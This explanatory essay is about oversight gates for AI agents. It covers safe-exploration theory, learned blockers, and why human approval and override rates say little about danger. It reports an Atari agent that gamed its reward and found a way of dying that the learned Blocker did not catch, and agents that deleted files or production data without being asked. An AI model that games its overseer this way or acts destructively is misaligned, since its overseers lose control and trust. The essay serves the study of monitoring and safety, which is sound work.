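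A heavy tail of regret is therefore a different problem from a heavy tail of losses. Fan and Glynn's result holds even when no single reward is extreme. Their measure of regret counts expected rewards rather than actual ones, so each of the company's unreviewed actions adds $99 of regret whether it does nothing or destroys a database. Reviewing always gives the same result, so it can't have an unlucky start. The danger is that allowing actions looks good until a catastrophe happens. The chance of having had no catastrophe falls exponentially with the number of unreviewed actions, but at the company's rate it takes 69,000 actions to halve.

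Wrong assumptions about rewards make the regret tail heavier. If rewards are normally distributed with twice the variance that the designer assumed, the probability of regret above *x* falls only as 1/√*x*, and expected regret grows at nearly √*T* or faster instead of logarithmically. If the variance is right but each reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, that probability falls no faster than about *x*<sup>−1/3</sup>. A reviewer's decisions could easily be correlated like this if the reviewer is tired for an afternoon or the agent repeats one kind of task.

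*Bandit algorithms* (Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2020) proves that this fragility is unavoidable for algorithms with logarithmic regret when the class of possible rewards is broad enough. It proposes algorithms that remain reliable over such classes but whose regret grows slightly faster. Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. Exploring 1 + *b* times as much changes the tail of the regret distribution from 1/*x* to 1/*x*<sup>1+*b*</sup> or lighter, while expected regret rises by a factor of only 1 + *b*. For a gate choosing how to handle file edits, that extra regret is small relative to the protection it gives. For the company, however, doubling the exploration would mean about 760,000 unreviewed actions and nearly eight expected catastrophes in the first million.

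The regret tail is somewhat lighter when rewards take only two values. If the medium setting really succeeds 60% of the time and the next best 40%, Fan and Glynn's formula implies that the probability of regret above *x* falls as about *x*<sup>−1.8</sup>. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (April 2026), Panda and Agrawal extend the analysis to much broader classes of rewards. They prove that a well-designed algorithm has a regret tail no heavier than about 1/*x* when rewards are bounded, or when they are heavy-tailed with a known moment bound. The true tail may be lighter in both cases. They find the exact rate for rewards with a fixed, finite set of possible values, which would include a gate's yes-or-no scores. Heavy-tailed rewards therefore needn't make very large regret more likely, provided the designer knows the moment bound.

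### Predicting from an unknown spread

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that Bayesian learning can produce a heavy-tailed prediction even when outcomes follow a normal distribution, if the standard deviation is unknown. An observer who has seen a few outcomes has to average over every standard deviation that could have produced them, including some very large ones. With a standard prior and ten observations, the prediction for the next outcome is a Student *t*-distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The chance of a result more than six times the distribution's scale above the average is then about 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in a billion for a normal distribution with a known standard deviation.

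More observations bring the prediction closer to a normal distribution, but for any finite number of them its tail still falls as a power of the outcome. If harm grows exponentially with the outcome, it eventually outpaces any power, so the expected harm is infinite no matter how much data the observer has. Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem and applied it to climate change. In his model, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people's consumption falls toward zero, so society should apparently give up almost anything to insure itself. He could make the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, but the answer then depended heavily on that minimum.

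William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the predicted distribution has a heavy enough tail and the value of an extra dollar rises fast enough, without limit, as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss can be finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. He agreed that the choice of distribution matters a great deal when extreme outcomes are possible.

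Nordhaus's objection is strong for a company, whose financial losses can't exceed what it owns and can be made to pay. Its expected loss is therefore finite, although it may depend mostly on that limit, as it did for the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.8. But unlike the climate, an agent works within permissions that the company sets. If those permissions kept any single action from destroying more than $10,000, the break-even rate would be 1 in 10,000, and the company could show with 95% confidence that the agent met it after 30,000 clean actions. At a million actions a year, that would take 11 days.

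## Can a learner explore safely when some mistakes cannot be undone?

If permissions cap every loss at $10,000, a company can let its agent learn by trial and error, because it can afford the errors. Some jobs don't allow such a cap. For example, an agent that maintains a production database needs permission to change it, so its gate has to prevent the first catastrophe rather than learn from it. Researchers call this problem safe exploration, and it can be solved only under strong additional assumptions.

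### Two untried actions

Nearly all regret guarantees assume that a learner can recover from any mistake. For bandits, they assume that rewards are bounded. If one turn can cost at most $1, a learner with ten options can try them all for at most $10 and earn the money back later. When actions have lasting effects, researchers usually use a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the learner from one state to another with some probability. Guarantees for these models usually assume either that the learner is periodically reset to its starting point or that it can always reach any state from any other.

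*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what happens without these assumptions with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later turn, the other leads to a state that gives no reward, and the learner can never leave either state. Nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, so the learner has to guess. A wrong guess loses *T* − 1 in reward over *T* turns, so the expected regret is about *T*/2, and the average loss per turn does not shrink as *T* grows.

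Some guarantees avoid this result by comparing the learner only with the best possible performance from the state it has reached. All actions are equally useless in Hell, so a learner there has no further regret. An agent that had erased the company's database would also score perfectly by this measure if it then managed the empty database well.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A learner can escape the problem if it has somebody to ask. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the learner sees a situation *x*<sub>t</sub> on each round and either chooses an action *y*<sub>t</sub> or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximize the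 product

μ<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) × μ<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>) × … × μ<sub>T</sub>(*x*<sub>T</sub>, *y*<sub>T</sub>),

which is its chance of getting through all *T* rounds without a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

Multiplying the payoffs makes this a much stricter standard than averaging them would. The company's agent has a payoff of 0.99999 on each action, but the product over a million actions is about 0.005%. Ordinary bandit theory requires only that the average loss per round shrink toward zero, while Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk to shrink toward zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

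Their first theorem shows that if the share of rounds on which the learner asks the mentor tends to zero, then in the worst case its regret tends to 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. This holds even if the learner knows in advance every situation it will meet.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner find it in another. Suppose there are 30,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The learner asks no questions in at least 29,000 sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 483,000 times. If the risk changes as fast as the situation does (*L* = 1 in the notation below), each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 120,000, but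 after so many wrong guesses the learner has only about a 2% chance of having avoided catastrophe.

The mentor's answers in this construction follow no pattern, and the second theorem shows that a pattern makes safe learning possible. The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that a learner could learn in ordinary online learning, where mistakes do little harm. This excludes classes so flexible they can fit any set of answers. For some classes, the situations must also be reasonably spread out, because an adversary could otherwise keep choosing the hardest case.

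The second condition, local generalization, is that similar situations have similar answers. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, then

|μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

for some constant *L*. Copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation therefore adds little risk.

The algorithm gives a weight to each rule the mentor might be following. On a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of the rules that would have answered differently. On the other rounds, it draws a rule according to the weights, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It takes the action that rule recommends only if its record includes a close enough situation in which the mentor chose the same action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

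The learner never observes payoffs, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. A thousand uneventful deletions therefore don't make it less likely to ask the mentor about the next one. Whether it asks depends on whether the mentor has already chosen deletion in a similar situation. The longer the planned run, the more similar the situations must be. When one number describes each situation, a learner that plans eight times as many actions needs a match four times as close. In AIP's graduation ladder, by contrast, an agent gains autonomy through a series of good results.

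The theorem's growth rates depend on *n*, the number of features needed to describe a situation. The table applies these rates to a million actions but leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows the trend rather than a forecast.

| Features | Share of actions on which the learner asks | Extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 53% | 28% |
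| 10 | 72% | 52% |

If these figures were exact, the company would come out ahead with one or two features. With one, it would save $900,000 in reviews and have an expected loss of $100,000. With five, it would save less than $500,000 and have an expected loss of about $2.8 million. Describing a shell command and everything it might affect surely takes more than two features.

Measuring similarity is also hard. During the cleanup that erased Matt Shumer's files, a gate that compared only the text of commands might have found many similar commands that a person had approved, while one that worked out which folder would be erased should have found none and asked a person. The learner needs a reliable measure of how far each situation is from earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know the right way to describe them. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a learner with a careless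 mentor will be about equally careless.

### Staying safe and doing the job

The 2024 model rewards only safety. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues also require the learner to do useful work in a world where its actions have permanent effects. They compare the total reward collected by the mentor and the learner, who start in the same state but may later reach different ones. If the learner ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven, the gap between their totals therefore keeps growing as the mentor collects more reward.

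They prove that an algorithm loses at most (*T* + 1)*R* in reward if it meets the earlier guarantee, which keeps its total extra risk below *R* in every problem that satisfies the similarity condition. This holds because "catastrophe" in the first model can stand for any departure from the states the mentor would have reached. The learner never sees payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and the bound covers all these departures at once. A departure reduces reward by at most one unit on each remaining turn.

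Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

*T*<sup>(2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)</sup>,

again ignoring logarithms. For a million actions, this gives about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, no earlier work had proved that an agent can earn high reward and gradually become self-sufficient in an unknown and unlimited environment where some mistakes are permanent.

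Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and it assumes that the learner can see everything relevant about its situation and measure distances perfectly. The learner also starts with no data, which is unnecessarily pessimistic for a company that has already reviewed a million actions. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce how many questions the learner asks.

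### Learning with nobody to ask

Reviewers may be unavailable, or too few for the number of agents. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe fallback, an action known to cause no catastrophe. In each round, the learner either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. A list of *n* numbers, *x*, describes each situation, and its distance from the origin, ‖*x*‖, measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The reward for committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most *L* per unit of distance.

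They first show that a single careless commitment can be infinitely costly. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − *L*‖*x*‖, and the learner always commits on the first round. Abstaining would have paid 0, so

expected regret ≥ E[0 − (1 − *L*‖*x*‖)] = *L* E‖*x*‖ − 1.

If the average distance is infinite, as with the heaviest-tailed Pareto distributions, the regret is infinite too. Many standard bandit algorithms have this flaw because they begin by trying every option once. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first, or committing only with some fixed probability, doesn't help, because the learner still commits without considering how unfamiliar the situation is.

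Even a cautious learner has no safe way to learn about the situations it meets if all of them are unfamiliar. Suppose every situation lies at distance *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, and a coin toss determines which of two worlds the learner is in. In one world committing always earns a reward of 1, and in the other it loses *LT* − 1. The learner cannot find out which world it is in by abstaining. If it ever commits, its expected regret is at least (*LT* − 1)/2, and if it never does, its expected regret is *T*/2. Either way, regret grows in proportion to *T*.

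Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin, with a radius of ln *T*, and always abstains outside it. Within the region it divides the space into small cubes. It commits in each cube until the results show with high confidence that committing there loses money, and from then on it abstains in that cube. The region is small enough that losses inside it are bad but tolerable. If situations come independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows no faster than about

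(*L* + σ²) *T*<sup>(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)</sup> (ln *T*)<sup>*n* + 1</sup> + *T* × Pr(‖*x*‖ ≥ ln *T*),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the cost of abstaining from work outside the region that might have been worthwhile.

The first term grows quickly with the number of features. For a million rounds, the trusted region contains about 2,800 cubes with one feature, 600,000 with two and 44 million with three. With three features, the learner could never visit most of the cubes. The bound is loose even with one feature. If the constants equal 1, it allows a regret of about 1.9 million, although a learner that always abstained would lose at most 1 million. The actual regret may be much lower, but the guarantee is of little use for runs of this length.

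The smoothness assumption matters even more for the company. The algorithm learns by trial and error inside the trusted region, and this is tolerable only because rewards can't change sharply between neighboring situations. If one routine-looking cleanup saves $1 and the next destroys $10 million of data, *L* has to be very large, and the possible loss inside the region grows with it. The learner also has to know *L* and σ beforehand.

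### Methods that start with a safety margin

Other methods also start from a safe option, but the learner must know how much room for error that option leaves. Conservative bandits, for example, must keep their rewards above a baseline. Liaw and Plaut explain that, to avoid any violation, such methods generally rely on knowing both the most that one round can violate the limit and the margin by which the safe option satisfies it. The learner can then limit its exploration so that even the worst results would stay within the margin.

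Suppose the company will tolerate an average cost of $2 an action. Review costs $1 an action, which leaves a margin of $1. The learner cannot rule out that every unreviewed action would lose $10 million. To be certain of staying within the limit on average, it can therefore skip review for only about one action in 10 million, or one every ten years. Even that action could destroy the database, because the limit applies only to the average.

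Safe Bayesian optimization relies on risk changing smoothly between nearby settings. It starts from settings known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process, like the one in Ou's gate, to estimate the risk of settings near them. Suppose a machine at its current speed is 2 units below its vibration limit, and each step up in speed adds at most half a unit of vibration. The next four steps are then safe to try, and measurements there may justify going further. This works well for a machine with a dial and a sensor that shows how close it is to the limit. A shell command usually has neither, and an agent that deletes the right folder can't measure how close it came to deleting the wrong one.

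Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, do without a margin or smoothness but accept some damage. Each option in their bandit returns a signal of 1 if it did damage and 0 if it didn't. In the strictest version, the algorithm drops an option the first time it does damage. It therefore never drops a perfectly safe option, and it eventually finds every unsafe one as long as it keeps trying all the options that remain. If option *a* does damage with probability μ<sub>a</sub>, the algorithm tries it 1/μ<sub>a</sub> times on average before dropping it, so the expected number of unsafe trials is at most

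1/μ<sub>1</sub> + 1/μ<sub>2</sub> + … + 1/μ<sub>M</sub>,

where *M* is the number of unsafe options.

This total stays finite however long the algorithm runs, whereas ordinary bandit regret keeps growing. Castellano and colleagues conclude that finding the safe options is easier than finding the best one. This guarantee is valuable when the damage is a blown fuse, but not when it is a $10 million loss. If the designer tolerates a small rate of damage, the algorithm drops options more slowly, because it needs more than one damaging result to be confident that an option's rate is too high.

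Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make the same point about robots in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. A learner that gets safety information only when it fails must fail a few times during training. Their method deliberately overestimates the danger of each action, and in five simulated robot tasks it reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Even with a 50% reduction, the company would still have five catastrophes a year.

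### A learned copy of the overseer

A person can supply examples of dangerous actions without letting any harm occur, by blocking each one just before the agent carries it out. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with agents that learned to play Atari games. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked any action the team had defined as catastrophic. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to copy these decisions, and it took over for the next 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold for blocking low, accepting that it would block some safe actions so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones.

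The catastrophe in Pong was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

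Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was dying on the first level, but agents can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level than by moving on to the second. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably been trained on too few examples like that to block it, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

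The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. This is a good result for a game, but the same improvement would leave the company's agent with a catastrophe rate of 1 in 5 million, still twice the break-even rate.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human work the method needs:

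*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*,

where *C* is the total time, *t* is the time a person takes to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, judging a frame took 0.8 seconds, one frame in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Starting with an agent that careful would have raised the total to 110 days of continuous work. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, they estimated at least a year.

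The company's agent also attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 actions. Collecting 120 examples would take 12 million reviews, 12 years and $12 million, even if catastrophes on a company's servers were as easy to recognize as a paddle near the bottom of a screen. Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work, such as asking the person only about unfamiliar states and using agents that seek out catastrophes in simulation.

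### Agents that forget the danger

Saunders and colleagues compared the Blocker with a simpler design, in which the agent received a huge penalty for each catastrophe but nothing stopped it from causing one. The agent might have learned to avoid catastrophes after only a few, but it never stopped causing them. To find out why, they studied how often the blocked agent still attempted catastrophes in Pong. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts ceased when they stopped the agent from learning and made it always choose its most probable action.

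A neural network tends to forget what it no longer trains on. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a simple game in which an agent earns more reward the higher it climbs a hill, but falls off a cliff if it climbs too far. The agent quickly learned to stay away from the edge. But it trained on a store of its recent experience, and as it avoided the cliff, examples of falling disappeared from the store. In the remaining examples, higher positions always earned more reward, so the agent eventually climbed from every position and fell again.

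Their remedy is a second network that estimates the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It keeps a permanent store of the states that came before past catastrophes, and half of its training examples always come from that store. The main agent receives a penalty proportional to the estimated danger. On the hill, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 attempts.

Results in other games were mixed. In a game where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a network that predicted danger only five steps ahead sometimes warned too late for the agent to recover, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps. In the Atari game Asteroids, the method raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest, the score rose but the agent lost lives about as often as before. The method also cannot learn to predict catastrophes until some have occurred.

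A gate that learns from overrides can forget in the same way. Ou's gate gives old answers less weight, which helps it follow a reviewer whose standards change. But if a reviewer refused one disastrous command two years ago and has approved hundreds of ordinary ones since, that refusal may hardly count. A designer could avoid this by storing refusals of irreversible actions separately and never reducing their weight.

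### Newer models of when people step in

Researchers have recently returned to copying human interventions, now with language-model agents and real robots. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes 400 recorded sessions, containing more than 4,200 human and agent actions, in which people worked alongside a web-browsing agent. Training language models on these sessions made them 61.4–63.4% more accurate at predicting when users would step in. In a user study, people rated agents that used these predictions 36.8% more useful. This is good evidence that an agent can learn when its user wants to be involved, but usefulness ratings don't measure whether it avoids rare disasters.

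*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) proposes a monitor for coding agents that can suspend the agent's work and ask a person for missing information or permission. Its training labels depend on whether stepping in would help the agent finish its task. That makes sense for productivity, but an agent can finish its task and destroy something else along the way. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to interrupt a robot, how to correct it and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a safety backstop.

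*Q-OIL* (2026) compares three ways to predict when human supervisors will interrupt a robot. Random guesses, made as often as people actually intervened, were right 8% of the time. A model that predicted an interruption whenever the robot's action looked poor was right 11% of the time and caught 45% of the actual interruptions. A third model, which looked at whether the robot had recently made progress, did best on both measures. These supervisors seem to have stepped in more because the robot was stuck than because its next action was bad. A gate trained on interventions like these would learn to call for help when work stalls, so it could miss a command that erases the wrong folder without any delay.

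## What does an override rate measure?

People who review an AI agent's actions, like those supervising robots in *Q-OIL*, often step in for reasons other than danger. They change their minds, dislike a file name or want the job done another way. They also approve some dangerous actions without noticing the danger. The denial rate, which is the override rate for actions an agent proposes, therefore reflects reviewers' preferences and oversights as well as the dangers they catch.

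### Two kinds of denial

Let *b* be the base rate of dangerous actions, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless actions that the reviewer denies. The denial rate is then

*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Here *bc* is the share of all actions that are dangerous and stopped, and (1 − *b*)*f* is the share that are harmless but denied. A designer who wants to know how dangerous the agent is needs *b*, but a log of approvals and denials gives only the sum of these two shares. The software installation example avoided this problem by assuming that every denial was correct (*f* = 0) and that the reviewer stopped every dangerous action (*c* = 1), which makes the denial rate equal to *b*.

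Without those assumptions, very different agents can have the same denial rate. Suppose one agent proposes a bad action 1 time in 100 and its reviewer catches every one, while another proposes a bad action 1 time in 10 and its reviewer catches a tenth of them. If neither reviewer denies anything harmless, both agents have a denial rate of 1%.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They therefore override the same agent 13 times as often on plans as on single actions. Someone may reject a plan just because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure danger.

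Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The figure alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Measuring how carefully people review requires knowing which actions were dangerous, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

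Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers also added little to the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so a system that blocked every command flagged by either the testers or the classifier would have caught 89.6%.

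The study is good evidence that people working through routine prompts can miss an obvious danger. With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. But the figure may not apply to an engineer guarding a company's database. The testers had no real project to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. The vendor also ran the study itself and published it to support making the classifier the default.

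*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier missed far more dangerous actions when tested on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to confirm every few steps won't make them behave safely, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the planted commands.

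Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs.

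Even so, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The recommendation is consistent with the study, because someone who checks a few important changes a day may be much more attentive than someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the day.

### How little the danger changes the rate

Suppose a reviewer denies 3% of harmless actions and, like the testers, catches 13.6% of dangerous ones. The table shows the expected results of a million reviews at different base rates.

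| Base rate of dangerous actions | Dangerous actions denied | Harmless actions denied | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 30,000 | 3.000% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 29,997 | 3.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 136 | 29,970 | 3.011% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,360 | 29,700 | 3.106% |

When 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 1 denial in 2,200 concerns a dangerous action. If the agent took dangerous actions ten times as often, the denial rate would rise from 3.001% to 3.011%. The rate would rise by the same amount if the reviewer denied one more harmless action in every 10,000.

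With *n* prompts in each of two periods, the standard error of the difference between their override rates is about √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / *n*). For the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, each period needs about 25 million prompts. Even with that many, a test would miss the rise half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 50 million prompts per period. The company in the running example would need 25 years to collect 25 million prompts for one period.

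Recording the reasons for denials helps a lot. If reviewers marked the denials that concerned real danger, a designer could ignore the rest. In 100,000 prompts, the tenfold rise would then increase the expected number of marked denials from about 1.4 to about 14, which would be hard to miss. But the count would still leave out every dangerous action the reviewer approved, and would also depend on how alert the reviewer was.

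A low catch rate also raises the company's break-even probability. For this reviewer it is

$1 / (0.136 × $10,000,000) ≈ 7 in 10 million.

The break-even rate was 1 in 10 million with a perfect reviewer. The agent's true rate is 1 in 100,000, nearly 14 times the new break-even rate, so each $1 review still prevents an expected loss of $13.60. But reviewing every action now stops only about 1.4 of the ten catastrophes a year, and the others cost about $86 million. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the break-even rate rises to 2 in a million. A worse reviewer therefore makes it easier to justify skipping review, even though the agent is no safer.

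### Rare targets are easy to miss

The catch rate tends to fall as dangerous things become rarer. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches of airport baggage images and mammograms.

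Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening were found by all six, so those seven were visible to someone expecting to find cancer. The later session differed in other ways too, since the radiologists knew it was a study, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated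 when the patients seemed real.

Detection can be much worse when targets are even rarer. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed data from a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs's paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), reports that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency.

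This makes improvements look larger than they are. Suppose a dangerous item goes from 1% of bags to 0.15%, and detection falls from 92% to 27%. The item is about seven times rarer, but searchers catch it about 23 times less often. A rule based on those catches would greatly overestimate how much safer the bags had become.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets are rare. They found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other things, but a large shift, about 1.8 standard deviations, in how much evidence people needed before they reported a target. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals. It may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half the eligible results had usable data.

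The shift was also larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. A reviewer who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar reassurance, even if the command was risky.

Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This explanation favors gates that ask fewer, more important questions.

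The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Reading a shell command is also different from searching a picture. Still, the testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the planted commands even though those commands were clearly dangerous.

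### Overrides in hospitals and test cars

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drugs that could interact badly. A doctor who overrides the warning prescribes the drugs anyway, which is like releasing an action that a gate has blocked. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of these warnings and reports an average override rate of 79.8%.

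A gate that people often override would normally be a candidate for loosening, and many drug warnings probably are unnecessary. But the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. At the average override rate, that is a range of about 26 to more than 700 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 warnings. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. Doctors often gave reasons such as "Will monitor", which make it hard to tell whether they had considered the warning or were just tired of warnings.

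False alarms can also make people ignore true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains that overriding can become a habit, so that doctors overlook alerts that could have prevented harm. A high override rate can therefore come from a system that warns about the wrong things or from doctors who no longer read the warnings.

An override rate also depends on how the system presents its warnings. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one hospital's review system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 0.99% of those that triggered reminders. Part of the difference reflects how serious the problems were, but the hospital had also downgraded some categories to reminders, which made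 those prescriptions more likely to go through. A designer can therefore change an override rate by changing the type of alert, without changing anyone's judgment about the drugs.

Self-driving cars are a public example of using override counts to measure safety. When a test driver takes control because of a technical failure or other concern, the industry calls it a disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in California in 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise averaged 12,221, and that the companies questioned the value of these figures.

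People kept drawing conclusions from disengagement rates. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that the developer Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and wrote that the data was not "exactly a vote of confidence". Nuro's software might have become worse, but its cars might also have been testing harder routes, or its drivers might have started taking over sooner, which would make testing safer. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene.

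The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. The latest year's reports cover more than nine million test miles but leave out vehicles operating under deployment permits, which let developers offer their services to the public. California has since dropped disengagement reporting. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because it counted precautionary and routine interventions.

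California will still count a takeover when a malfunction stopped the software from driving reliably. The California DMV also proposed tracking crashes, sudden hard braking and cars that get stuck, which don't depend on a driver's decision to step in. A gate could similarly record what an action did or could have done, as well as whether a person objected.

### When tired approval looks like safety

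A gate that learns from denials can give an agent more freedom just because the reviewer is tired. Suppose a reviewer begins by denying 3% of harmless actions and 17% of dangerous ones, but after many prompts is tired and denies only 0.9% and 5%. The denial rate has fallen by more than two-thirds, although the agent has not changed. A rule based on the assumption that fewer denials mean a safer agent would relax the gate.

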